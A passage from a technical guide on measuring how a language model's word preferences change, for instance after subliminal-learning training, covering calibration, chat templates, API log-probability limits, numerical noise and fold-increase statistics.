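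A content-free input, such as "N/A", tests whether "owl" has become more likely everywhere. The input contains no question about animals, so a rise in the word's probability can't come from the model answering one. This test provides little evidence of preference, because no animal is a natural reply and all animal names have tiny probabilities.

The prompts are most informative when used together. The table gives three hypothetical results, each as the change, in nats, in log P(owl) − log P(lion) from the baseline model to the treated model.

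| "Name an animal" | "What is your favourite animal?" | "N/A" | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +1.5 | 0.0 | The change is specific to questions about favourites |
| +1.5 | +1.5 | 0.0 | "Owl" has become a more likely answer to questions about animals, with or without a preference |
| +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | "Owl" has become more likely after any text |

### What calibration research found

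Content-free inputs come from research on classification, where a model's leaning towards one answer is an error to correct. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few solved examples followed by a new case, and read the probabilities of the possible labels. Reordering the same four examples could move one GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%. They traced this instability to the model's bias towards labels that occurred often in the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in its training text. In a test with 14 equally frequent topics, the model predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

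To measure the combined bias, Zhao and colleagues kept the examples and replaced the new case with "N/A". An unbiased model would score this as 50% positive and 50% negative, but GPT-3 gave 61.8% to "Positive". They then divided each label's probability by its content-free probability and chose the label with the highest result:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{examples}, x)}{P(y \mid \text{examples}, \text{content-free input})}$$

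This ratio has the same form as Holtzman and colleagues' correction, but with "N/A" in place of the domain string. "Calibrate Before Use" averaged the denominator over "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. Its correction, called contextual calibration, raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

Later work showed that "N/A" is not free of content. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that on sentiment tasks, calibrating the open model GPT-J with "N/A" biased it towards the positive label. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word worked better on average. They also found that the subject matter can cause bias. GPT-J had no preference between the labels "hate" and "neutral" when given random English words, but it put 95% on "hate" when given random words from a set of tweets collected for hate-speech detection. The two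 labels were almost equally common in that data.

Fei and colleagues therefore calibrated with random words from the task's own texts, averaging over 20 sequences of typical length. Across 24 datasets, this improved the average score of GPT-J by 20% and that of GPT-3 by 18%. On three sets of tweets with no solved examples in the prompt, contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's score from 56.0 to 30.9, while calibrating with the in-domain words raised it to 65.9.

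Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, examined tasks that compare two texts, such as judging whether a sentence answers a question. If both slots contain "N/A", the texts match, which biases the model towards predicting that one follows from the other. Random words have a similar problem because they can appear related by chance. Zhou and colleagues estimated the model's bias by averaging its outputs over a batch of real questions instead of using artificial inputs.

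Research from 2026 has not produced a reference that works everywhere. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested 12 open models with yes/no, three-option and four-option questions. Its method averages each option's log-probability over about 100 questions, balanced so that each answer is correct equally often, and subtracts that average. On the yes/no version of bAbI, a reading-comprehension test, this raised the accuracy of the base Llama 3.1 8B model from 59.0% by 28.9 points, while batch calibration raised it by 26.5 points and contextual calibration by 11.8. Contextual calibration lowered the same model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points on four-option exam questions, but it gave the largest gain of the three methods on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

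Bhatt and Ivanova also tried to reuse corrections. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 10.4% of transfers between prompt formats succeeded, as did 10.4% between models of the same family and 21.9% between datasets. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no", but does not try to remove this leaning. A content-free reading from one model or prompt therefore can't replace a reading from another. The researcher has to take one from both the treated and the baseline model, with the same template and answer opening as the main prompt.

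*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes these methods in a common form. For two labels, each predicts "positive" if

$$\log P(\text{positive} \mid x) - \log P(\text{negative} \mid x) > c,$$

and they differ only in the reference point $c$. It is the content-free difference in contextual calibration, the random-word difference in Fei and colleagues' method and the batch average in Zhou and colleagues'. A measurement of preference has the same form, with "owl" and "lion" as the labels and the baseline model's reading on the same prompt as the reference point. Any leaning that both models share, such as one towards common words, cancels.

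However, the researcher should not apply batch calibration to the preference prompts. It is meant to correct a classifier's leaning on questions that have correct answers, but here the leaning is what the researcher wants to measure. If a model names owls after every prompt about favourites, the batch average contains that preference, and subtracting the average removes almost all of it. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a related limit in a system that divides by a running average of its own outputs, raised to the power 0.75 to remove only part of the estimated bias. Accuracy still falls when the true answers are very unevenly distributed.

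It is therefore better to report the content-free change next to the main result than to subtract it from the score. If the gap between "owl" and "lion" grows by 1.6 nats after the preference question and by 0.4 after "N/A", subtraction attributes 1.2 nats to the question. That figure is correct only if the general rise and the question's effect are additive, and it also depends on how the model happens to respond to "N/A". Several unrelated inputs, such as Tang and colleagues' arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, make the check less dependent on one string.

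### From the prompt to the answer position

To get a meaningful reading from a chat model, the researcher needs to put the question in the model's chat template, which surrounds each message with special tokens that mark whose turn it is. The last of these opens the model's reply. If the researcher leaves it out, the model predicts how the user's message would continue, and "owl" becomes unlikely for reasons unrelated to preference.

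Templates also add text to the prompt. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) prints the prompts used for several open models. The Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompt includes a system prompt telling the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Replacing this with an owl-loving system prompt removes the identity text as well as adding the preference. The prompts for two DeepSeek reasoning models end with a marker that opens a block of reasoning, so the next token begins a chain of thought rather than an answer. Llama 3.1's template adds a date, and if the software fills in the current one, measurements on different days use slightly different prompts. The safest habit is to save the complete text, including special tokens, and check that it is identical for both models.

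The researcher can remove much of the remaining uncertainty by writing the start of the reply, such as "My favourite animal is the", after the marker for the model's turn and reading the probabilities for the next token. This skips any disclaimer and determines which form of the word is natural. It also hides changes in how often the model would have answered at all, so it is useful to take a reading without the opening as well. If a hosted API does not accept a half-written reply, the prompt can ask for one word, or end with a label such as "Response:", as Bhatt and Ivanova's prompts with worked examples do.

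The opening should not list the candidates. A list such as "Choose one: owl, lion, fox or cat" would put nearly all the probability on those four words, but it would also make each word more likely because it appears in the prompt, and favour those near the end. Zhao and colleagues saw this in a factual recall test that gave GPT-3 four solved examples. GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers in 50.2% of its predictions, although repeating one was correct only 24.7% of the time. If the experiment requires a list, the researcher should rotate its order.

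A forward pass over a prompt of 12 tokens returns 12 distributions, each predicting the next token, and the answer is in the last one. If the prompt ends with "My favourite animal is the", the 11th distribution gives the probability of "owl" in place of "the". A similar error occurs when software processes prompts of different lengths together and adds padding tokens to the right of the shorter ones, because the last position in those prompts is then padding. Printing the ten most likely tokens exposes both mistakes, because few or none of them will be animals.

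### Checking that the candidates hold the probability

A more systematic check is to add up the probabilities of all the acceptable answers. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They gave four Qwen and Llama models the records of 768 patients and asked them to classify each patient's risk of diabetes as HIGH or LOW. The prompts varied in what they said about how bad missed cases were relative to false alarms. Running 180 combinations of model and prompt on each patient produced 138,240 classifications.

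For each one, Liu and colleagues took the next-token probabilities at the last position of the prompt. They summed the forms of "HIGH", with different capitals and with or without a leading space, into a total $q_H$, and did the same for "LOW" to get $q_L$. The two totals together averaged at least 99.9% in every model and never fell below 98%. Practically all the probability was on the two permitted answers, so the researchers could rescale them without discarding much:

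$$P(\text{HIGH} \mid \text{HIGH or LOW}) = \frac{q_H}{q_H + q_L}$$

The same formula would be misleading if both totals were small. With $q_H$ at 0.06% and $q_L$ at 0.04%, it also gives 60%, but the model would almost never write either word. The log-odds, $\log q_H - \log q_L$, have the same problem, so a report also needs to give the sum, $q_H + q_L$.

For an open question about animals, the sum should cover a long list of animals, not only the target and controls. The researcher should fix the list in advance and include all the usual forms of each name. If the list holds 85% of the probability in the baseline model and 82% in the treated model, both models are answering the question, and comparing "owl" with "lion" is meaningful. If the list held only 20% in the treated model, the researcher would need to look at the most likely tokens before interpreting the results. The model might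 be starting to write "snowy owl", opening with a quotation mark or producing nonsense.

A high sum shows that the model is answering in the expected form, but the wording may still not be neutral. In Liu and colleagues' study, adding a sentence that gave missed cases and false alarms equal costs shifted every model's results compared with giving no cost statement. When they raised the stated costs across three phrasings, only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing moved in the right direction for both kinds of error and in a consistent order. Some responses depended on the wording, so a preference measurement needs paraphrases, which a later section treats as a statistical unit.

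### When the interface hides the target

This assumes access to the full distribution, but APIs often return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, or none at all. Chauvin and colleagues found that, among the OpenRouter endpoints that returned log-probabilities, Fireworks AI and Azure gave the top 5 tokens, xAI the top 8, and the other providers the top 20.

Access also changes without much notice. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, so a researcher who needed only the first token had to pay for 15 more. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported tests of newer models. GPT-5.1 returned the top 5 tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced a server error for any request for more than the top token, although GPT-5.4 later returned 20. Another request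 failed with the message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. In a second thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user posted a working request for the top 20 tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, the model in Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment.

If "owl" is missing from a list of the top $k$ tokens, its probability is unknown but bounded. It can't exceed the probability of the last token on the list, $p_k$, or the probability left over after all the listed tokens:

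$$P(\text{owl}) \le \min\left(p_k,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\right)$$

The leftover probability is the tighter bound when a few tokens hold almost all of the probability. For example, if five tokens other than "owl" hold 99.9% and the least likely of them has 0.5%, "owl" has at most the remaining 0.1%.

If the baseline's list ends at 0.05% without "owl", and the treated model gives "owl" 0.4%, the probability has risen at least eightfold. If "owl" is on the baseline's list but missing from the treated model's, the researcher gets an upper limit on the rise. If it is missing from both, the researcher can't tell from the data how large the rise is. Filling both gaps with the cut-off values would be a serious mistake, because cut-offs of 0.05% and 0.1% would show a doubling of "owl" that comes entirely from other tokens. When the researcher sums the probabilities of several forms of the word,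 each missing form adds its own bound.

### Numerical noise

Even with full access, the same model and prompt can give slightly different probabilities. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of additions affects the result. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 bits for the digits of a number, compared with 10 in FP16 (also 16-bit) and 23 in FP32 (32-bit).

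BF16 has only seven fraction bits, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125. Two logits in that range can differ only by a multiple of 0.125, and each step changes the ratio of their probabilities by 13%. The step in the same range is 0.016 in FP16 and about two millionths in FP32.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of this grid. In two BF16 runs on the same question, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% as the next token, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap between the two log-probabilities was 0.125 nats in the first run and zero in the second, a difference of exactly one step. The swap changes the answer's text from that point on, and in a preference measurement the same shift is a 13% error in a ratio that should not have changed. Converting the finished logits to FP32 does not help, because the rounding has already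 happened.

Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, traced most of the error to rounding between stages. The main computations inside each stage already run in 32 bits, but the software rounds the results to 16 bits before passing them on, and the errors grow from layer to layer. The team also found that answers rarely change until the accumulated error passes a threshold, because a small error can't change which token is most likely when that token has a clear lead. But even a small error changes the measured log-probabilities.

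Running the whole model in FP32 nearly eliminates the problem. When Yuan and colleagues tested a DeepSeek reasoning model on mathematics questions, more than 90% of the answers diverged at some point between hardware configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Zhu and colleagues found that generation was 4.2 to 13.1 times slower in FP32. That slowdown is a serious drawback for a commercial service but manageable here, since a reading takes one forward pass and a study might need a few hundred readings.

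If FP32 does not fit in memory, the researcher can measure the noise, but not by repeating the same request on an idle machine. Ten identical readings would show only that the rounding was the same each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a GPU repeatedly multiplying the same two matrices gives bitwise identical results. The main source of variation is the load on the server, according to a passage from the post that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. The load determines how many requests the server processes together, which affects the order of the arithmetic.

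In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) varied the load by running each test prompt in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16 with randomly chosen exam questions. They calculated the standard deviation and range of each token's probability over repeated runs. In all four models they tested, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied considerably, while those near 0 and 1 varied much less.

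The same logit error distorts a fold increase more when the target word is rare. If an error of $\delta$ affects only the logit of a token with probability $P$, then for small $\delta$ the probability changes by about $P(1-P)\delta$ and the log-probability by about $(1-P)\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, a probability of 50% changes by 1.25 percentage points, which is 2.5% of its value, while a probability of 0.01% changes by only 0.0005 points, which is 5% of its value. The relative change matters here because a fold increase is a ratio.

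The researcher can follow Fu and colleagues' procedure, using the log-probability in place of the probability. For each reading, the researcher places the prompt in a batch with a different set of unrelated requests and records log P(owl) − log P(lion). Taking the difference within each reading removes any noise that the two words share. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the mean of ten readings has a standard error of about 0.016. Both models should run on the same hardware and software, in the same precision and with the same range of batch sizes. Otherwise, a systematic difference in rounding can be mistaken for an effect of the intervention, and more readings will not average it out.

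### Logprob tracking: testing for any change at all

Chauvin and colleagues' logprob tracking, introduced in the first section, shows how much such repeated readings can detect. It uses the letter "x" as its prompt and tests only whether two sets of readings come from the same distribution. The method collects $N$ readings from each of two models, or from one API at two times. Each reading lists the top tokens and their log-probabilities. When a reading lacks a token that appears in others, the method gives that token the lowest log-probability in the reading. The true value can be no higher than this, so the method tends to understate differences.

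It then averages each token's log-probability over the readings from each model, and takes the mean absolute difference over all $n$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Noise alone makes $S$ larger than zero. A permutation test determines how large $S$ would be if nothing had changed. The software pools the $2N$ readings, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of $N$ and recalculates $S$. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an $S$ at least as large as the real one. With ten readings from each model there are 184,756 possible splits, so even a small sample can give strong evidence. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the noise, but the readings must be interchangeable if the models are the same. If all of one model's readings come from a busy server and all of the other's from an idle one, a low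 p-value may reflect the load.

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some on 1 to 512 examples, one per step, and removed weights from others or added random noise. They mixed the test prompts with random user requests to create realistic noise, and used ten readings per model in each comparison. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that comparing the original with an altered model gives a higher $S$ than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

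Logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.915 on average, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for a test that compares 50-token responses. Longer prompts barely helped, with the AUC differing by about one percentage point between the shortest prompt and one of 33 tokens.

LoRA fine-tuning was much harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning, which was detectable after a single step. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Tang and colleagues used it for students that learned from a teacher's probabilities. After one step on the smallest Qwen model, the weights had moved about 3,000 times less with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning. A null result on "x" after brief LoRA training is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

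Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if $S$ exceeded 1 nat and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change.

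When preferences are measured through an API, the provider may update the model between the baseline reading and the treated reading, and the update then becomes part of the apparent effect. Alternating the two kinds of reading reduces this risk, and sending "x" to the unmodified model at the start and end of the session can reveal a change in between. But $S$ can't replace the comparison of "owl" with its controls. It doesn't reflect the direction of any change and weights all tokens equally, so it could have the same value for a model that has come to prefer owls as for one that has come to prefer lions.

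## Computing the fold increase

The researcher now has a log-probability for the target and for each control, in both models, after every prompt. The fold increase summarizes these log-probabilities in one number. Research groups summarize such data in different ways, and the two definitions below are one choice.

Let $P_B(w)$ be the probability of a word $w$ in the baseline model and $P_T(w)$ its probability in the treated model after the same prompt. The raw fold increase is their ratio:

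$$R(w) = \frac{P_T(w)}{P_B(w)}$$

The adjusted fold increase divides the target's raw fold increase by the geometric mean of the controls' raw fold increases. For a target $t$ and $K$ controls $c_1, \dots, c_K$,

$$A = \frac{R(t)}{\left(R(c_1) \times \dots \times R(c_K)\right)^{1/K}}.$$

On the log scale, the division becomes a subtraction and the geometric mean becomes an ordinary average. If $\Delta(w) = \log P_T(w) - \log P_B(w)$ is the change in a word's log-probability, then $\log R(w) = \Delta(w)$ and

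$$\log A = \Delta(t) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta(c_k).$$

In the invented example below, the probability of "owl" rises from 0.2% to 1.0%.

| Word | Baseline model | Treated model | Raw fold increase | Change in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "owl" | 0.20% | 1.00% | 5.00 | 1.61 |
| "lion" | 2.00% | 4.00% | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| "fox" | 0.40% | 1.00% | 2.50 | 0.92 |
| "cat" | 1.60% | 5.00% | 3.13 | 1.14 |
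| Controls, averaged | | | 2.50 | 0.92 |

The raw fold increase is 5. The controls rose 2.5-fold, so the adjusted fold increase is 5 / 2.5 = 2, or 1.61 − 0.92 = 0.69 nats. Roughly half of the rise on the log scale is therefore a general rise in animal words. The probability of "owl" has doubled relative to the controls, but "lion" and "cat" are still four and five times as probable, so this does not show that the model now favours owls.

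If the researcher averages the controls' folds with a geometric mean, swapping the two models changes the adjusted fold increase from 2 to exactly 1/2. An arithmetic mean would give 1.97 in one direction and 1/2.03 in the other, so the size of the effect would depend on which model came first.

### The log probability bias score

In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) used an earlier form of this calculation to study social bias in BERT, a Google model that learns to fill in masked words. To test whether BERT associates programmers with men, they masked the first word of "he is a programmer" and read the probability of "he", which they called $p_{tgt}$. They then masked "programmer" as well and read the probability of "he" again. This second probability, $p_{prior}$, shows how likely "he" is in a sentence with that structure when the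 model has no information about the occupation.

The logarithm of $p_{tgt}/p_{prior}$ measures how much the word "programmer" raises the probability of "he". Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues (2024), in *The BIAS Detection Framework*, explain why the division is necessary: a model may predict "he" more often than "she" in any context, for instance because its training text refers to more men. Kurita and colleagues then subtracted the same quantity for "she":

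$$\log\frac{p_{tgt}(\text{he})}{p_{prior}(\text{he})} - \log\frac{p_{tgt}(\text{she})}{p_{prior}(\text{she})}$$

Kurita and colleagues named the result the log probability bias score. It has the same form as $\log A$ with a single control. "He" corresponds to "owl", "she" to "lion", $p_{tgt}$ to the treated model's probability and $p_{prior}$ to the baseline's. However, their two probabilities come from different sentences given to the same model, while a fold increase compares two models on the same prompt.

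Suppose BERT gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 10% in the sentence about a programmer, and 50% and 20% when "programmer" is masked. "He" is six times as probable as "she" in the full sentence, but it is already 2.5 times as probable with "programmer" masked. The word "programmer" accounts for the remaining factor of 2.4, or 0.88 nats.

Kurita and colleagues found statistically significant associations in all five categories they tested, including careers with men and families with women. An older test, based on the similarity of BERT's internal vectors, found none. The effect sizes Kurita and colleagues report range from 0.85 to 1.13. Exponentiating them does not give fold increases because, as Puttick and colleagues explain, the effect size is the difference in mean scores divided by a standard deviation across words.

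Recent work on hidden preferences uses similar scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the log-probability of one animal's name from that of another, averages this margin over 40 items and tracks its change during training. That change is the log of an adjusted fold increase, with the subtracted animal as the only control. The study trains a student under each of two judges and takes half the difference between the two students' changes, which cancels any change common to both. The common change varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as widely as the part that depended on the judge.

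*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compares 30 preferences at once. For each of 30 colours, for example, the researchers train a student on unrelated text from a teacher that prefers that colour. They then compute the change in log-probability of each of the 30 colour names, averaged over ten questions. In the resulting table, each row is a teacher and each column is a colour name. From each entry they subtract its row mean and its column mean, then add back the mean of the whole table. Subtracting the row mean is close to subtracting controls, because it removes any increase shared by all the colours in that student. Subtracting the column mean removes any change in that colour shared by all the students.

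A row mean includes the target and its close relatives, so it is not quite an average of controls. The target contributes only 1/30 of the weight, but its relatives can affect the result a great deal. In the student of a teacher with a preference for vermilion, the log-probability of "red" was 10.89 nats higher than in a control student, while that of "vermilion" was only 0.16 nats higher. If "red" were the only control, the adjusted fold increase for "vermilion" would be about 1/46,000, even though the word itself had become 17% more probable.

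### Averaging over prompts

The fold increase usually differs from prompt to prompt, and the result can depend on how the researcher averages it. Suppose "owl" becomes ten times as probable after one prompt and a tenth as probable after another. The arithmetic mean of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, which looks like a large increase, but the geometric mean is 1, which looks like no change. A third option is to average the probabilities before dividing, which gives a ratio of averages. The table applies all three methods to invented pairs of prompts with these same two fold increases.

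| Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Arithmetic mean of folds | Geometric mean of folds | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% → 1% | 10% → 1% | 5.05 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1% → 10% | 10% → 1% | 5.05 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2% → 20% | 1% → 0.1% | 5.05 | 1 | 6.70 |

The ratio of averages changes because it gives more weight to prompts on which the word was already common. With $n$ prompts,

$$\frac{\sum_i P_{T,i}}{\sum_i P_{B,i}} = \sum_i w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{P_{B,i}}{\sum_j P_{B,j}},$$

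so it is a weighted arithmetic mean of the folds, with weights proportional to the baseline probabilities. In the first row of the table, Prompt 2 has 99% of the weight.

The arithmetic mean of the folds is the least useful of the three. A fold can rise without limit but can't fall below zero, so large rises outweigh equally large falls. Suppose the log folds are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 nat. A typical fold is then 1, but the arithmetic mean is $e^{1/2}$, or about 1.65, a 65% increase that comes entirely from the spread of the values.

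Chauhan and Shah (2026) found such a skewed distribution in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, where they measured how telling a small Llama model that it loves a certain number changes the probabilities of 56 animal names. They divided each name's probability by its probability after an empty prompt and, for each animal, kept the highest ratio across the numbers they tried. The ratio exceeded 1 for 52 animals and exceeded 10 for 35. A bell curve fitted the logarithms of the ratios well ($R^2 = 0.92$), so it is natural to average the ratios on a log scale.

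The geometric mean gives every prompt equal weight, including those where the word is very unlikely. Suppose the probability of "owl" stays the same on nine prompts and rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred thousand on a tenth. The tenth prompt contributes 9.2 nats, so the mean is 0.92 nats and the geometric mean fold is 2.5. A reader would conclude that owls had become much more popular, although the model would still almost never name one after the tenth prompt. A geometric mean of 1 can also hide large changes in opposite directions, as in the table, so the researcher should plot the individual folds or at least give their range.

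The ratio of averages measures how many times as often the answer will be "owl" if a user picks one of these prompts at random. It is a misleading measure of whether the model's preference has shifted generally, because one prompt that happens to favour owls can determine the ratio.

The geometric mean is the better default for measuring a shift in preference. If an intervention adds the same amount to the logit of "owl" relative to the controls on every prompt, every prompt gives the same adjusted fold increase, regardless of its baseline probabilities. Averaging the log folds then treats the prompts as repeated measurements of one quantity. The order of averaging also doesn't matter, because the mean adjusted log fold over prompts equals the target's mean change in log-probability minus the controls' mean change. Only the probabilities of a word's different forms, such as "owl" and "Owl",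 need to be summed before taking the logarithm. If some prompts paraphrase the same underlying question (a stem), the researcher can average within each stem first, so that a question with ten paraphrases does not count ten times.

### Ceilings and tiny baselines

The baseline probability limits the raw fold increase to $1/P_B$, which is 500 for a word that starts at 0.2% and 5 for one that starts at 20%. A fivefold increase therefore raises the first word to only 1% but the second to 100%.

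Tiny baselines cause the opposite problem by inflating the fold increase. A rise from one in a billion to one in a million is a thousandfold increase, but the model still almost never says the word. Even when the final probability is high, the fold increase can depend heavily on the baseline. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* includes a test with politicians in which the control student answered "Trump" about 0.06% of the time and the treated student about 78%, a 1,300-fold increase. If the control student had answered "Trump" 6% of the time, the same final rate would have been a 13-fold increase.

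BehnamGhader and Milios (2022), in *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages*, abandoned a normalization of this kind partly because of tiny denominators. They examined separate BERT models for English, Greek and Persian. To find which groups a model associated with rudeness, they divided the probability of a word such as "Americans" in "[MASK] are rude" by its probability when "rude" was also masked. The models did not give accurate low probabilities for rare words, and the denominators became so small that these words scored far higher than all the others. BehnamGhader and Milios switched to scoring whole sentences for this reason and because Greek adjectives change with gender, which a score for one word can't accommodate.

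They were comparing many words within one model, where a few inflated ratios ruin the ranking. A study of a single target is less affected, but inflated ratios also distort its results when it compares a common animal with a rare one or averages over prompts with very different baselines. Kurita and colleagues reduced the problem by using common words such as "he", "she" and "flower", because many of the original test words made their template sentences ungrammatical, which lowered the probabilities.

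Another remedy is to add a small constant to both probabilities before dividing. Zhao and Zhong add $10^{-12}$ in their main analysis. This prevents division by zero and has no visible effect on a baseline of 0.01%, but it shrinks the fold increase for words whose baseline probability is near or below the constant. For example, a rise from $10^{-13}$ to $10^{-10}$ is a thousandfold increase, but adding the constant reduces it to 92-fold. Anyone who does this should report the constant and check that the conclusions hold with a different one.

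A tiny baseline may also mean the researcher has measured the wrong form of the word. In Zhao and Zhong's unmodified Qwen model, "blue" held 88.5% of the combined probability of the 30 colour names, but its actual probability averaged 0.02%. They scored lower-case names at the start of the reply and did not add capitalized forms. Their large log changes therefore describe shifts among strings that the unmodified model would rarely have written.

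### Fold increase, difference and odds ratio

The difference in probability, $P_T - P_B$, is the simplest alternative. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) use it to measure animal preferences in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. They sum the probabilities of the forms of each animal's name, average the total over 50 prompts and report the change in percentage points. Across five models, training on number sequences from animal-loving teachers raised the target animal's probability by 3.0 points on average, compared with 0.03 points for training on neutral sequences.

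A difference shows how much the model's answers will change, but not how unusual the change is for that word. Tang and colleagues also report differences. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, students that beat every control gained a median of 35.3 percentage points. The median was 0.8 points when the two models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order. A gain of 0.8 points is an 81-fold increase from 0.01%, but only a 1.08-fold increase from 10%.

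The odds ratio compares odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event with probability $P$ are $P/(1-P)$, so

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{P_T/(1-P_T)}{P_B/(1-P_B)}.$$

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies how Llama 2 responds to a factual question when the prompt forbids the correct answer. It measures changes in odds because this works for probabilities close to 0 and close to 1. In its example, a token's probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. The difference is less than one percentage point, the log-probability rises by only 0.01 nats and the raw fold increase is 1.01. But if the other logits stay the same, the token's own logit has to rise by 9.22 to produce this change. The odds rise from 99:1 to about 1,000,000:1, an odds ratio of roughly 10,000, whose natural logarithm is also 9.22.

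Wang and colleagues prove that this agreement is exact. Adding $c$ to one logit and leaving the rest unchanged always adds $c$ to that token's log-odds. The next table shows how each measure changes when the target's logit rises by 3.

| Baseline | Treated | Difference (percentage points) | Raw fold increase | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.20% | 0.19 | 20.0 | 20.1 |
| 1% | 16.9% | 15.9 | 16.9 | 20.1 |
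| 50% | 95.3% | 45.3 | 1.9 | 20.1 |
| 99% | 99.95% | 0.95 | 1.01 | 20.1 |

For a given odds ratio, the difference in probability is small when the baseline is near 0 or 1 and largest in the middle. The raw fold increase is close to the odds ratio for rare words but becomes less sensitive as the baseline rises. In the first example, "owl" went from 0.2% to 1.0%, which gives an odds ratio of 5.04 and a raw fold increase of 5, so the choice between them hardly matters.

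The ceiling does not limit the adjusted fold increase. In the 50% row, every other word falls to 0.095 times its former probability. Dividing the target's fold increase of 1.9 by 0.095 gives 20.1, the same as the odds ratio. The two measures are equal whenever only the target's logit changes, but they differ when the controls' logits change too, and then the adjusted fold increase is more informative about preference. In the first example, the odds ratio of 5.04 includes the general rise in animal words, while the adjusted fold increase of 2 removes it.

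The high sensitivity of log-odds near 100% is not always useful. Most users will not notice whether a model names an owl 99% or 99.9999% of the time. The increase of 9.22 nats between those rates may be the most interesting part of the result for research on the model's internal workings, but the difference in probability, about one percentage point, is more relevant to a claim about behaviour.

Zhao and Zhong checked how much the choice of scale affected their results. In the student of the vermilion-loving teacher, "red" had the largest gain in log-probability, but "scarlet" ended up with 83% of the colours' combined probability, compared with 17% for "red" and 0.0014% for "vermilion". The answer whose log-probability rose most can therefore differ from the one the student is most likely to give. They also correlated the log gains with the final mean probabilities over all pairs of different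 traits, after removing row and column means from both, and got only 0.26 for colours, 0.31 for animals and 0.46 for cities.

The scale also affects whether rare words seem easier to shift than common ones. Chauhan and Shah found that rarer animals had larger folds. The animal's baseline explained 70% of the variance in the log fold, but only 9% of the variance in the difference. They attribute most of the apparent effect to arithmetic. The log fold is $\log P_T - \log P_B$, so a plot of it against $\log P_B$ has $\log P_B$ on both axes and tends to slope downwards even if $P_T$ is unrelated to $P_B$. The log odds ratio has the same problem, and the baseline explained 70% of its variance too.

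They also acknowledge that the negative slope could instead mean that the prompt really did raise the log-probabilities of rarer words more. If it had raised the log-probability of every rare animal by the same amount, the slope would have been zero. Two unrelated probabilities, with no such effect, would give a slope of −1 on average. The observed slope of −0.545 is roughly halfway between these values, so it does not settle which interpretation is right.

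The difference in probability has the opposite bias, because the same fold increase produces a larger difference for a common word. When Yanagisawa and colleagues fine-tuned models on neutral data, the probabilities of initially more likely animals drifted by more percentage points. This would happen even if every animal's probability drifted by the same proportion. Before claiming that a model acquires rare preferences more easily than common ones, the researcher should compare targets with similar baseline probabilities.

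Comparisons between models need similar care. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* does not compare effect sizes across models, because the same update moved the margin about 2.5 times as far in Llama as in Qwen. It also does not compare them across animal pairs, because the baseline margins differ by two orders of magnitude.

### What to report

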